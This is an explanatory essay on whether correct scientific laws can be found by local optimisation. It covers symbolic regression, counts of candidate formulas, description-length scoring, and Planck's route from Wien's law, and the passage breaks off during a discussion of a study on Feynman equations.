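# Finding a Correct Theory Among Many Wrong Ones: What the Search-Space Argument Says About Learning by Local Optimisation

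## What is the argument that correct theories are hard to reach by small steps?

For any set of measurements, someone could write down enormously many equations, and nearly all of them would be wrong. Supporters of the search-space argument conclude that people and machines have little chance of discovering the correct scientific law by improving a guess in small steps. Physicists and AI researchers have each supplied parts of the argument. It bears on machine learning because neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learn through many small adjustments.

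### Looking for a formula

Suppose someone drops stones down wells and times them. A stone falls about 5 metres in one second, 20 in two and 45 in three. The rule is d = 5 × t × t, where d is the depth in metres and t is the time in seconds. A program that has only these three measurements must search for the rule among all the formulas it can write. This set is its *candidate space*, and it includes d = 5 × t, d = 5 + t, d = t × t × t and infinitely many longer formulas. Searching for a formula's form and its constants together is called *symbolic regression*.

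The program scores each guess with a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the guess fits the data. A common loss is the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and measured depths. The formula d = 5 × t predicts 5, 10 and 15 metres, which are off by 0, 10 and 30 metres, so its loss is 333, while the correct rule has a loss of 0.

The program also needs a *move set*, the list of changes it may make to a guess in a single step. Two candidates are *neighbours* if one such change turns one into the other. If each step replaces one symbol with another, the neighbours of d = 5 × t × t include d = 4 × t × t (loss 33), d = t × t × t (loss 161), d = 5 + t × t (loss 361) and d = 5 × t × 5 (loss 733). The *error surface* is defined by the losses of all candidates and by which candidates are neighbours. People usually picture it as a landscape in which height stands for loss.

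*Local search* is any method that keeps a current candidate, compares it with its neighbours and moves to one with a lower loss. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) explains that programmers use it when there are too many candidates to check them all. The search stops at a *local minimum*, a candidate with no better neighbour, which may not be the best candidate overall.

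When candidates differ in a continuous constant, the corresponding method is *gradient descent*. For example, a search among the formulas d = a × t × t might start at a = 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss as a changes. Here the loss drops as a rises, so the method raises a by an amount proportional to the slope. With a step size of 0.01, a goes to 4.65, then 4.88, then 4.96, approaching 5. Training a neural network adjusts up to billions of constants at once in this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares the process to mechanics, because a model moves through the space of its constants in discrete updates and settles at a local minimum, much as a physical system settles into equilibrium.

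### The argument in premises

The argument has no standard text, and no single author seems to have defended all of its steps together. The version below is reconstructed from its scattered parts.

1. The candidate space is vast, far too large to check one by one.
2. Very few of the candidates are correct.
3. The correct ones are *isolated*: under the move set, no neighbour of a correct candidate is also correct.
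4. The loss of the wrong candidates gives no usable direction towards a correct one.
5. So local search, which steers only by the loss, cannot be expected to reach a correct candidate.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4, because correct theories can be rare and isolated and still be reachable by small steps. If the program can change the constant a in the stone formula by 0.01 at a time, there can be any number of candidate values, but only a = 5 is correct, and both of its neighbours are wrong. Premises 1 to 3 all hold, yet local search still reaches a = 5, because the loss decreases towards it from both sides.

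The search can also fail in a way the premises leave out, because the loss may point in the right direction along a path too long to finish. *Steepest ascent* treats problems in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables, so in practice the search may never stop. This failure is due to limited time, and a defender of the argument who relies on it should drop premise 4.

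### Equally wrong or nearly right

Premise 4 has two quite different readings, and writers on the subject slide between them.

On a *flat surface*, all wrong candidates have the same loss. A combination lock is an example. If the code is 4728, the lock stays shut at 4729 just as it does at 0000, and a thief facing 10,000 settings needs about 5,000 tries on average, whatever order he tries them in. The stone problem becomes flat if the program scores a formula 0 when it matches all three measurements exactly and 1 otherwise, even though the candidates, the data and the law stay the same. Flatness therefore depends on both the loss and the candidate space, so it makes little sense to call a law of nature hard to find in this way without saying how candidates are scored.

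On a *deceptive surface*, lowering the loss leads the search away from the correct candidate, usually towards a *near miss*, a wrong candidate that fits the available data almost as well as the right one. For example, with the averaged squares as the loss again, a program might start at d = 5 × t. Inserting one more factor of t at this point would give the correct formula, but the program tunes its constants first and adds a new one. The loss falls from 333 to 45 at d = 12.9 × t, and then to 5.6 at d = 20 × t − 16.7, the best straight line through the three points. Inserting the missing factor now gives d = 20 × t × t − 16.7, which raises the loss to about 5,300, so a search that accepts only improvements rejects the change.

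The trap exists because the constant and the power of t depend on each other. A constant of 20 works well when the power is 1 but very badly when it is 2. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that similar dependencies create many such traps, or local minima, in science as a whole. For example, choosing calculus as the basic language favours smooth and continuous models over discrete ones.

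Mabrok's paper comes closest to a single statement of the search-space argument. It gives every possible scientific framework f a cost C(f), which combines what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with, and how much it obscures (its "conceptual opacity"). Science is then modelled as gradient descent: new f = old f − η∇C(f), where ∇C is the slope of the cost and η is the speed at which the scientific community absorbs changes. Mabrok argues that the slope at today's science is close to zero, and that a better framework exists which incremental refinement can't reach. This is the deceptive version of the argument, which doesn't need the better framework to be isolated. It is more an analogy than a piece of mathematics, because nobody knows how to compute the slope of conceptual opacity in the direction of replacing differential equations with something else.

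The two versions predict different things, so an experimenter can tell them apart.

- On a flat surface the loss stays at its starting value until the search stumbles on the answer. The expected time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and separate runs give up at unrelated places.
- On a deceptive surface the loss falls quickly and then sticks. Separate runs finish at the same few near misses, and the search can do worse than random guessing, which at least nothing steers away from the target.

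The failures also differ in what the search returns. A search that fails on a flat surface returns nothing of value. The stone search above returns a line that passes within four metres of every measurement. That line is of some use between one and three seconds, but it predicts a fall of 183 metres in ten seconds, when the rule gives 500. A single new measurement at ten seconds would show that the line is wrong. On a flat surface, new measurements would not make the wrong candidates any easier to tell apart, and only a smaller candidate space or a loss that gives partial credit would help.

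Whether a surface is deceptive also depends on the moves a searcher can make, because those moves define what counts as a small step. A program that refits its constants after every change of form escapes from the straight line at once, since refitting changes 20 and −16.7 to 5 and 0. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) discusses a harder case, a function of N bits called H-XOR. For a searcher that flips one bit at a time, the function has 2^(N/2) local optima, or 1,024 for a string of 20 bits. The function is not deceptive for a searcher whose representation captures its structure.

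### Three ways for two theories to be close

Talk of small steps also presupposes some idea of distance between theories, and there are at least three in play.

Theories can be similar in their symbols but differ in their physics. In a 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the physicist Adam Brown, who leads a science and reasoning team at Google DeepMind, compares Newton's law of gravity with the law for electric charges at rest. In each law, the force equals a constant times the product of two masses or two charges, divided by the distance squared. The equations differ only in a sign and their letters. But like masses attract while like charges repel, and Brown traces the difference in sign to the different kinds of particle that carry the two forces.

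Two theories can be close in their predictions even if their equations look nothing alike. For example, Newton's theory and general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, agree to great accuracy for nearly everything in the solar system.

Two theories can also be close *in what exists according to them*. Newton's and Einstein's theories are far apart in this sense, because Newton's has a force acting between bodies, while Einstein's has curved spacetime and no gravitational force. Vedral observes in *The Principle of “No Minor Tweaking”* that in such revolutions in physics, the new theory contains the old one as a special case but has different basic entities.

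Each of these distances belongs to a different part of the argument. A program usually searches by changing symbols or constants, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. When a physicist says that no series of small changes leads from Newton to Einstein, the claim is mostly about what exists according to each theory. If "far apart" keeps one meaning throughout the argument, some premises lose their support. For example, a force is very different from a curved spacetime, but we can't infer from that difference alone what the loss will be along a path between the two sets of equations.

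### Who holds which premise

Premises 1 and 2 are the least contested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, combines them in his essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, where he marvels that general relativity was correct "from all the vast space of possibilities". A commenter there objects that the theory's equation, G = 8πT, is extremely simple. The objection has some force, but G abbreviates a long expression in the curvature of spacetime, and the equation is short only for someone who already has that abbreviation. In *AI for physics & physics for AI*, Tegmark (2020) thinks the general problem of symbolic regression is probably NP-hard, which means roughly that no method is likely to solve every case without the computation growing extremely fast as the formulas get longer. He adds that the functions people care about often have symmetries, which can break a long search into shorter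 ones.

Premise 3 draws on physicists who call fundamental theories rigid. Vedral describes quantum physics this way. Arkani-Hamed, in *The Inevitability of Physical Laws*, says that present-day physics as a whole is rigid, in that it is hard to modify without losing its successes.

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) gives the idea its best-known philosophical form in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls an explanation good if it is hard "to vary while still accounting for what it purports to account for", and bad if it is easy to vary in this way. Every detail of a good explanation helps account for the thing being explained, so changing the details ruins the explanation.

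Deutsch's main example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year when a marriage contract and a magic seed force her daughter Persephone to return to the underworld. Deutsch invents a rival myth in which Persephone escaped and returns every spring to take revenge by blowing cold air into the underworld, which drives the hot air up to us. It fits the same observations but gives nearly the opposite explanation. If the Greeks had learned that the southern hemisphere's seasons are reversed, they could have patched their myth by saying that Demeter banishes the warmth to the south. The true explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, cannot be patched this way. It fails if the moon replaces the sun, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. If the two hemispheres had turned out to share their seasons, its defenders could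 not have adjusted it to fit.

This resembles isolation, but it differs from isolation on an error surface, where a good theory and a bad variant of it can score the same. Deutsch describes a variant of the tilt theory in which the seasons come when the tilt theory predicts in the known world, and at those same times everywhere else. It agrees with every observation an ancient Greek had, so a loss that measures only fit gives it the same score as the real theory. Deutsch rejects it because it has stopped explaining anything, which an average of squared errors doesn't measure. In a later paper, *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he says that an explanation improves as the things it explains, and other good explanations, constrain it more tightly. He adds that his purpose there requires no precise criterion, though a search program does require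 one. On Deutsch's view, simplicity can't stand in for that criterion, since "Demeter did it" is very simple and very easy to vary.

Deutsch also comes close to the flat version of premise 4, but only for bad explanations. He writes that exchanging one refuted myth for another brings nobody "one jot closer to the truth". But he does not draw the argument's conclusion. He says that new theories come from modifying and recombining existing ideas, and that people can reject most false theories as bad explanations without doing any experiments. A searcher who can do that has far fewer candidates to consider than premise 1 suggests.

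AI researchers supply premise 4 for the case that interests them most. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Newton's theory fitted the data so well that no gradient led towards general relativity. His reason is that the loss was already near zero, which makes Newton's theory a near miss rather than an example of the flat version. He also suggests that an optimiser might have preferred to patch Newton's theory with an undiscovered planet, in which case the surface is deceptive. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related argument without referring to surfaces. He says that Copernicus proposed that the Earth orbits the sun against everything in the "training dataset" of his day.

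## How many candidate equations are there, and how much data does it take to single one out?

Premise 1 is that there are too many candidates to check one by one. The candidates can be counted once we fix which symbols a formula may contain and how long it may be. Their number grows very fast as the allowed length increases, but the amount of data needed to single one out grows slowly. A searcher can therefore have enough data to identify the right formula but no practical way to find it.

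### Counting formulas as trees

Every formula corresponds to a tree. In the stone rule with its constant written as a letter, d = c × t × t, the last multiplication to be calculated is at the top, and two branches lead down to its inputs. One input is a symbol, and the other is a second multiplication with two branches of its own. The symbols at the ends of the branches are the leaves. A formula with k two-input operations has k + 1 leaves.

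Towfighi (2019), in *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search*, counts candidates by taking each tree shape in turn and filling it in every possible way. With q kinds of operation and r leaf symbols, there are q^k × r^(k+1) ways to fill a shape that has k operations. The number of shapes is the *Catalan number* C_k. To find it for k = 3, put one operation at the top and share out the other two. Both can go on the left (2 shapes), both on the right (2 shapes), or one on each side (1 shape), which makes 5. Continuing in this way gives 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, or in general C_k = (2k)! / (k! × (k+1)!). So

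number of formulas = C_k × q^k × r^(k+1).

Suppose the operations are +, −, × and ÷, and the leaves are the time t, the stone's mass m and a constant c that the program fits. With two operations there are 2 × 16 × 27 = 864 formulas. With five there are 42 × 1,024 × 729, or about 31 million, and with ten about 3.1 × 10^15. Towfighi also allows functions of one input, such as sine, which make the totals larger.

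Many of these formulas are equivalent. Of the 864 with two operations, ten express the stone rule. Six are ways of writing c × t × t, such as (c × t) × t and t × (t × c). The other four divide by the constant, as in (t × t) ÷ c, and give the same curve when the program sets c to 0.2 instead of 5.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, measured how much removing such duplicates shrinks a whole search space. They generated all 5.2 million formulas of up to ten symbols that can be built from one variable, fitted constants and six operations. Their program merged the formulas it identified as equivalent, leaving 134,234, or about one in 39. The true number of distinct formulas is somewhat lower, because the program misses some duplicates.

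Duplicates also waste search time. The most common way to search for formulas is *genetic programming*, which keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines the better ones, and discards the worse. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) compares the formulas such a program visits with a full list of the distinct ones, for data on flow in rough pipes and on the motion of galaxies. The program explored only a small fraction of the list and kept evaluating formulas equivalent to ones it had already tried. In *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger (2025) report that these repeats made up as much as 60% of all evaluations for formulas of fewer than 15 symbols. The share of duplicates in the search space itself can be much higher, and is 97% in Bartlett and colleagues' count.

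Repeated formulas can help a search, as Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger explain. The formulas x + x and 2 × x have the same loss but different neighbours. Replacing one symbol turns the first into x ÷ x and the second into 2 ÷ x. A search can move between equivalent forms without changing the loss, then continue from whichever has the better neighbours. Duplicates also create a problem for premise 3. The formulas (t × t) × c and (t × t) ÷ c differ in one symbol, and both are correct when the program refits c. So the stone rule is isolated in this space only if equivalent formulas count as one candidate.

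Merging duplicates doesn't make it practical to check every formula. Even if only one in a thousand of the formulas with ten operations were distinct, about three trillion distinct formulas would remain.

### Enough information and too little computation

A *bit* of information is the amount that halves a set of equally likely candidates. There are 3.1 × 10^15 formulas with ten operations, which is a little less than 2^52, so about 52 bits are enough to single one out.

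That is not much data. A measurement accurate to one part in a thousand distinguishes about a thousand outcomes, so it gives about 10 bits if the candidates' predictions are spread evenly over the range. Six such measurements would give 60 bits. Real measurements give less, because predictions cluster and because some of the information goes into fitting the constants. Fitting a constant to three digits uses up about one measurement's worth. A few more readings usually make up the difference, preferably taken where the remaining candidates' predictions differ.

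The table compares the two requirements for the four operations and three leaf symbols above, assuming a computer that checks a million formulas per second.

| Operations | Formulas | Bits to single one out | Measurements at 10 bits each | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 864 | 10 | 1 | under a millisecond |
| 5 | 31 million | 25 | 3 | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10^15 | 52 | 6 | 99 years |
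| 15 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 79 | 8 | 14 billion years |

Each extra operation adds about five bits to the data needed, or half a measurement, and multiplies the computing time by about forty. Other areas of mathematics have the same gap between having enough information to determine an answer and being able to compute it quickly. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

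In practice, exhaustive search can cover only short formulas. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, says that a full search up to ten symbols takes about 200 hours on one processor, and that even far more computing power would add only about one symbol. By comparison, a formula with ten two-input operations has 21 symbols. He expects a rewritten program to reach about 13 symbols, mainly by handling duplicates better. *ERBench* (2026), a test suite for equation-finding programs, also describes plain enumeration as limited to impractically small formulas.

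A search can also fail when there is plenty of data. Desmond describes a test with 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. The exhaustive search found the exact formula, which is seven symbols long, while four of the five other programs returned only approximations.

So data can identify a law even when the candidate space is very large. The size of the space is an obstacle only to a searcher who has to visit most of the candidates, and whether that is necessary depends on whether the loss gives any guidance (premise 4). A proof that symbolic regression is NP-hard suggests that no method finds the law efficiently in every case.

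### Paying for complexity

The bit count assumed that the right formula would be the only one to fit. With real measurements, a longer formula can nearly always fit at least as well as a shorter one. For example, a polynomial with N constants can pass through any N points at different times. A searcher who judges formulas only by fit will prefer that polynomial to the right formula.

A common remedy is the principle of *minimum description length*. Imagine sending the data to a colleague as a message in two parts, first a formula and then the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual measurements. The best formula is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

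L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H).

Here L(H) is the length of the formula and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. A polynomial through every point needs no corrections, but its formula is long.

Bartlett and colleagues turn this into a score. The corrections cost −log P, where P is the probability that the formula, with its best constants, gives to the data. The formula costs

L(H) = s log n + Σ log c − (p/2) log 3 + Σ (½ log I + log |θ|).

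The first term is the space needed to record the formula's symbols, where s is the number of symbols and n is the number of different kinds. The second is the space for any whole numbers c that appear when the program simplifies the formula, and the rest is for the p fitted constants θ. Recording a constant to more digits takes more space, but rounding it worsens the fit by an amount that depends on I, which measures how sharply the fit deteriorates as the constant moves from its best value. The method uses the rounding that makes the total shortest. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

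Deciding what counts as short means deciding in advance which formulas to favour. Desmond shows that this score is nearly the same as a Bayesian probability calculation in which complicated formulas start with a lower *prior*, the probability a candidate has before anyone looks at the data. With little data, the prior decides the result. He applied the method to cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, for which there are effectively three measured numbers. The best-scoring formula for the energy that drives inflation was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is short but unlikely to come from any sensible physical theory. When Desmond used a prior that favours the patterns found in published theories of inflation, more ordinary formulas scored best.

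### How many short formulas fit real data?

Bartlett and colleagues used their full list to test whether observations single out the accepted law for the expansion of the universe, the *Friedmann equation*. In its simplest form, the equation is H² = A + B(1 + z)³, where H is the rate of expansion and z, the redshift, measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. They scored every formula on 32 measurements of the expansion rate based on the ages of galaxies, and separately on 1,590 exploding stars.

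The Friedmann equation came 39th on the first data set and 37th on the second. On the galaxy data the top-ranked equation was H² = A(1 + z)². It fits slightly worse than the Friedmann equation, by 1.1 nats, but is much shorter to encode. Its five symbols of three kinds take 5 log 3 = 5.5 nats, while the Friedmann equation's nine symbols of four kinds take 9 log 4 = 12.5. Overall it is ahead by 7.1 nats, which Desmond converts into odds of about 1,240 to 1. The preference for short formulas isn't the only reason for the ranking, since a more flexible version of the Friedmann equation came 829th and 202nd in a ranking by fit alone.

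These rival equations are wrong, but their predictions are close to the correct ones over most of the data. The top-ranked equation for the exploding stars was H² = A(1 + z)^(1+z), which looks nothing like the Friedmann equation but behaves similarly at small z, where both are almost a constant times 1 + z + z². Most of the data lie below z = 1. With the constants that Bartlett and colleagues fitted, the two predicted expansion rates differ by about 1% at z = 0.5, by 10% at z = 1 and by 67% at z = 2, so a few good measurements at high redshift would separate them.

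Making measurements more precise helps more than adding more of them. In a test on artificial data generated from the Friedmann equation, it took about 1,000 measurements for the equation to rank first when the errors were 20%, roughly those of the real galaxy data. With half that error, a few hundred measurements were enough, and with errors of 5% or less, ten were enough.

The method can also give a wrong conclusion a high probability when the data are too weak. Desmond describes a similar search for the formula that links the visible matter in galaxies to the accelerations inside them. Summed over all the formulas, the probability that the acceleration levels off at a constant value where there is little matter was almost 1. It was just as high for artificial data generated from a formula in which the acceleration keeps falling.

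In each case, the program evaluated every candidate and still ranked a wrong formula first, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

### When noise hides the formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) ask how much noise it takes for this to happen. They picked a formula and used it to generate 40 data sets at each noise level, adding random errors of a known size. They then ran the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that proposes small changes to a formula and samples candidates in proportion to their probability. Its prior comes from the equations in Wikipedia, according to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*. The researchers called the true formula learnable from a data set if the program found no formula with a shorter description.

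As the noise increased, the success rate fell abruptly. With 100 data points from one of the formulas, the true formula was always selected when the typical error was below about 0.6, and almost never when it was above 2. At high noise, the selected formulas were mostly trivial, such as a constant.

A calculation that compares only the true formula with a constant predicts the threshold well. Let δ be the spread of the true formula's values, σ the typical error, N the number of points and p the number of constants in the true formula. Let E be the extra cost in nats of stating it. The true formula has the shorter description when

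(N/2) log(1 + δ²/σ²) > E + ((p − 1)/2) log N.

The left side is the gain from the true formula's better fit, and the right side is the penalty for its complexity. For example, a formula with δ = 1, three constants and an extra penalty of 10 nats loses to a constant function once σ exceeds 1.7 if there are 100 points. With 400 points the limit rises to 3.5, because the gain grows in proportion to N while the penalty hardly changes. Enough points can therefore compensate for any finite amount of noise. The real threshold can be lower than calculated here, since a formula of intermediate complexity may beat the true one at a lower noise level.

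The paper concludes that above the threshold no method can recover the true formula, and Quanta extends this to every scientist, human or machine. The claim holds for someone who has only the data. They could still guess the true formula, but would have no reason to prefer it to a rival with a shorter description. Other information can supply that reason. Cosmologists believe the Friedmann equation because they derive it from general relativity, which has a great deal of independent support, not because it beats other equations on 32 measurements.

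### Does most of the evidence go into having the idea?

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the bit count to people. In 1919 a journalist is said to have asked Einstein what he would do if that year's eclipse observations contradicted general relativity. He replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

Yudkowsky thinks Einstein's confidence was reasonable. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, and a test worth only 20 bits would leave about a hundred wrong candidates. Yudkowsky argues that intuition can't remove this requirement, because a brain is a physical process and can't settle on the right answer without information connected to that answer. So Einstein must have had enough evidence to pick out his equations when he first thought of them. He probably had far more than enough, because it would be a strange coincidence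 if the theory needed 29.3 bits and his reading in physics supplied exactly 29.5.

The arithmetic supports the claim that most of the evidence goes into finding the hypothesis. Among 3.1 × 10^15 formulas, the first 52 bits of evidence bring the correct one to roughly even odds against all the others combined. Ten more bits raise the odds above 1,000 to 1. So more than four-fifths of these 62 bits are needed just to make the correct formula a serious contender.

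The step from this to Einstein's confidence is weaker. One commenter on the essay objects that dice rolls can also pick out a theory, though they aren't evidence. Physicists have never proposed anything like 10^15 theories, so pure luck can't explain a success in so large a space, but a mixture of evidence and luck could. With 42 bits of evidence instead of 52, about 700 candidates would remain. If 700 theorists each backed a different one, one of them would be right, with no better grounds than the other 699. Another commenter makes the similar point that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong.

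Another problem with the argument from coincidence is that evidence often builds up gradually, and scientists have good reason to publish an idea as soon as it looks promising. We should therefore expect many proposals to come when the evidence is only just sufficient. Yudkowsky answers that human brains use evidence inefficiently and need much more than the minimum. That may well be true, but it is a claim about psychology that the bit count doesn't establish.

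The number of bits needed also depends on which formulas the searcher favours at the start. If all 5.2 million formulas in Bartlett and colleagues' list start out equally likely, picking out one takes about 22 bits. Under their description-length score, encoding the symbols of the winning formula for the galaxy data takes only 8 bits. A theorist whose mathematical language already makes the right law short needs less new evidence to reach it, but we then have to explain the choice of that language.

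Yudkowsky argues that a person who has found the right theory must have had the evidence for it. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a person or program with the evidence will find the theory, and the search-space argument is about those that have not yet found it.

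## Are wrong equations really equally wrong?

Someone who can't check every formula has to use the loss to decide where to search next, but according to premise 4, the loss doesn't help with that. We can test this by taking an equation that physicists trust, changing one symbol at a time, and checking whether the new formulas all fit the data equally badly, as they would if the loss surface were flat.

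### One symbol away from Planck's law

Every warm object gives off radiation. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck found the law for how much energy a perfectly black object emits at each frequency. At a given temperature, the energy is proportional to

x³ / (eˣ − 1),

where x is the frequency divided by the temperature, times a constant. The table shows six formulas that differ from this one in a single symbol. The loss is the average squared error at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. The last three columns give each prediction as a multiple of the correct value.

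| Change | Formula | Loss | x = 5 | x = 1 | x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − to × | x³ / (eˣ × 1) | 0.010 | 0.993 | 0.63 | 0.095 |
| − to + | x³ / (eˣ + 1) | 0.026 | 0.987 | 0.46 | 0.050 |
| 1 to 2 | x³ / (eˣ − 2) | 0.090 | 1.007 | 2.4 | −0.12 |
| 3 to 2 | x² / (eˣ − 1) | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 to 4 | x⁴ / (eˣ − 1) | 5.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| ÷ to × | x³ × (eˣ − 1) | 3 × 10¹¹ | 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.011 |

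The worst of these losses is about 30 trillion times the best, so the loss surface around Planck's law is not flat. A formula that predicts no energy at all has a loss of 0.81. Four of the neighbours do better than that, and two do far worse.

The closest neighbour is Wien's law, x³/eˣ, which physicists used before Planck's. It is the first formula in the table, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Its ratio to Planck's law is 1 − e^(−x), which is close to 1 when x is large and close to 0 when x is small. The formula with the plus sign has the ratio tanh(x/2), which behaves the same way. That formula is also a law of nature, but for particles such as neutrinos instead of light.

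A local search that starts from Wien's law written as x³/(eˣ × 1) reaches Planck's law in one step, by replacing "×" with "−". If the program writes Wien's law as x³/eˣ, it has no "×" to replace and has to insert "− 1" instead. So the two laws are neighbours only if the move set allows that insertion or the program keeps the redundant "× 1".

The slope also depends on where the measurements are. At x = 5 and above, Wien's law is wrong by at most 0.7% and the plus version by at most 1.3%. Measurements only in that range, with errors of 2%, could not distinguish either from Planck's law, though they would easily rule out x²/(eˣ − 1).

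### From Wien's law to Planck's

Physicists were in this position until about 1900. For an object at 1,000 kelvin, x is 7.2 at a wavelength of 2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), where Wien's law is accurate to better than 0.1%. At 51 microns, x is 0.28 and Wien's law predicts only a quarter of the actual energy.

The law also had theory behind it. Wien had derived it from the motion of molecules, and Planck had derived it again from the theory of electromagnetic radiation, as he recalls in *On the Law of Distribution of Energy in the Normal Spectrum* (1901). Planck had even said publicly that the law must be true, as he admits in *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum*, the short paper he read in Berlin on 19 October 1900. By then Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim had reported deviations from the law, and Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had confirmed them at long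 wavelengths. According to SciTechDaily, Rubens visited Planck on Sunday 7 October, soon after measuring at 51 microns, and Planck had the new formula that evening.

Planck did not edit Wien's law symbol by symbol. He worked with the energy U of a small oscillator in balance with the radiation, and with its entropy S. The two are linked to the temperature T by dS/dU = 1/T. In units that make the constants equal to 1, the steps are:

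1. Wien's law corresponds to d²S/dU² = −1/U. Integrating gives 1/T = −ln U, so U = e^(−1/T).
2. At long wavelengths the energy grows in proportion to the temperature, so U = T. That corresponds to d²S/dU² = −1/U².
3. Planck put both terms in the denominator: d²S/dU² = −1/(U + U²). Integrating gives 1/T = ln((1 + U)/U), so U = 1/(e^(1/T) − 1).

The "− 1" comes from the added U². When U is small, U² is negligible and the formula reduces to Wien's law. Planck (1900) calls his choice by far the simplest one that does this and makes the entropy a logarithmic function of the energy.

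Planck still had no explanation for his October formula. According to *Steps to the Planck Function*, the October paper gave only the form of the law, with two undetermined constants. On 14 December he presented a derivation that used "energy elements" and introduced the constant h, which links their size to the frequency. In that second paper, *On the theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum*, he said he valued the formula mainly for its simple structure and its entropy expression, and less for its agreement with a few numbers. In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory* (1920), he described the October formula as a lucky interpolation that, however accurate, still needed a physical meaning. Physics World's *Max Planck* criticises the many textbooks that still say quantum theory began with a violent clash between classical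 physics and experiment.

Planck's discovery is a counterexample to the flat version of premise 4, since he reached a correct law by adjusting a nearly correct one, Wien's law. But he used more than the loss, a single number that could have shown him that Wien's law was failing but not where. He knew that it failed at long wavelengths and how the energy varied with temperature there, and he knew enough thermodynamics to choose a quantity in which the correction was one extra term. The two laws are also similar only in their symbols and some of their predictions. They differ greatly in what they imply exists, which the fit to the data did not measure.

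### Do similar formulas have similar losses?

A single example can't show whether correct equations usually have helpful neighbours. *Locality* is the extent to which neighbouring candidates behave alike. Towfighi notes that evolutionary algorithms need high locality to work efficiently.

A related measure is *fitness-distance correlation*, which Terry Jones introduced to express the difficulty of a search problem as one number. It requires a sample of candidates, the loss of each, and its distance from the correct answer, such as the number of steps needed to get there. The measure is the ordinary correlation between the two:

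r = average of (loss − mean loss) × (distance − mean distance) / (σ_loss × σ_distance),

where each σ is a standard deviation. If candidates get steadily worse with distance, r is close to 1. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) gives the thresholds that Jones found by experiment. In terms of loss, a problem is easy if r is at least 0.15, deceptive if it is −0.15 or lower, and hard in between. Papers that score candidates by fitness, where higher is better, reverse the signs.

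As expected, the correlation is 0.96 for the earlier stone formula, d = a × t × t with a = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 0.06 for the four-digit lock, with distance measured as the number of wrong digits. If the lock's loss instead fell with every additional wrong digit, except at the correct code itself, the correlation would be almost −1.

Only someone who already knows the answer can compute this measure. Because it is an average, it can also miss a trap right beside the correct candidate. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) recommends examining a plot of fitness against distance when the measure is near zero.

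In *Cluster Analysis of a Symbolic Regression Search Space*, Kronberger, Kammerer and colleagues (2021) tested locality directly. They listed about 160,000 distinct formulas in one variable, with no adjustable constants, and calculated each formula's output at 100 points between −5 and 5. They then grouped the formulas by how strongly their outputs correlated and, separately, by how many parts their trees shared. Grouping by output gave clear clusters, but the clusters based on trees were much less distinct and had little connection with how well the formulas fitted a test function. The researchers had expected the two groupings to match. They point out that multiplying by zero can make two almost identical formulas behave differently, while many dissimilar formulas give the same output.

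Kronberger and colleagues also suggest that a program could move towards a good formula through local improvements on the map arranged by output, at least for two of their five test functions. This is not very surprising, because with noise-free data the loss is the squared distance between a formula's outputs and the correct outputs. On a map that preserved those distances, the loss would by definition fall as the program got closer to the correct formula. The hard part is making the map, which Kronberger and colleagues did by first listing every formula. Newer programs are designed to learn a map instead. *SRCO* (2026) searches a learned continuous space rather than editing symbols, and *GENSR* (2026) is meant to place formulas with similar numerical behaviour close together.

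In *Smooth Symbolic Regression*, Pitzer and Kronberger (2021) report that the correlation between the scores of neighbouring formulas is usually very close to zero in genetic programming. They raised it by blending operations. Their program moves from x + y to x × y by gradually changing α in α(x + y) + (1 − α)(x × y), with a penalty for stopping halfway. On one benchmark the correlation reached as high as 0.999, though it was 0.547 with the largest steps they tried. A high correlation doesn't show that following the slope leads to the right formula, because a small enough step in any continuous space changes the loss only a little.

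### Local search on equations from physics

The most direct test is to run a local search on known laws and see where it stops. *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Dimensionally-Aware Genetic Programming Featuring Feynman Equations* (Durasevic, Jakobovic and colleagues, 2020) did this for 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with 100 noise-free data points for each.

Their program considered only formulas with the right physical units. It began with every product of powers of the variables that had those units, such as mass × height × gravitational acceleration for an energy. In one step it could replace part of a formula with another part in the same units, multiply or divide a part by a small whole number, or add or subtract a term in the same units. It always moved to the best formula it could reach in one step. It also rescaled each formula to fit the data, so it didn't have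 to search for constant factors.

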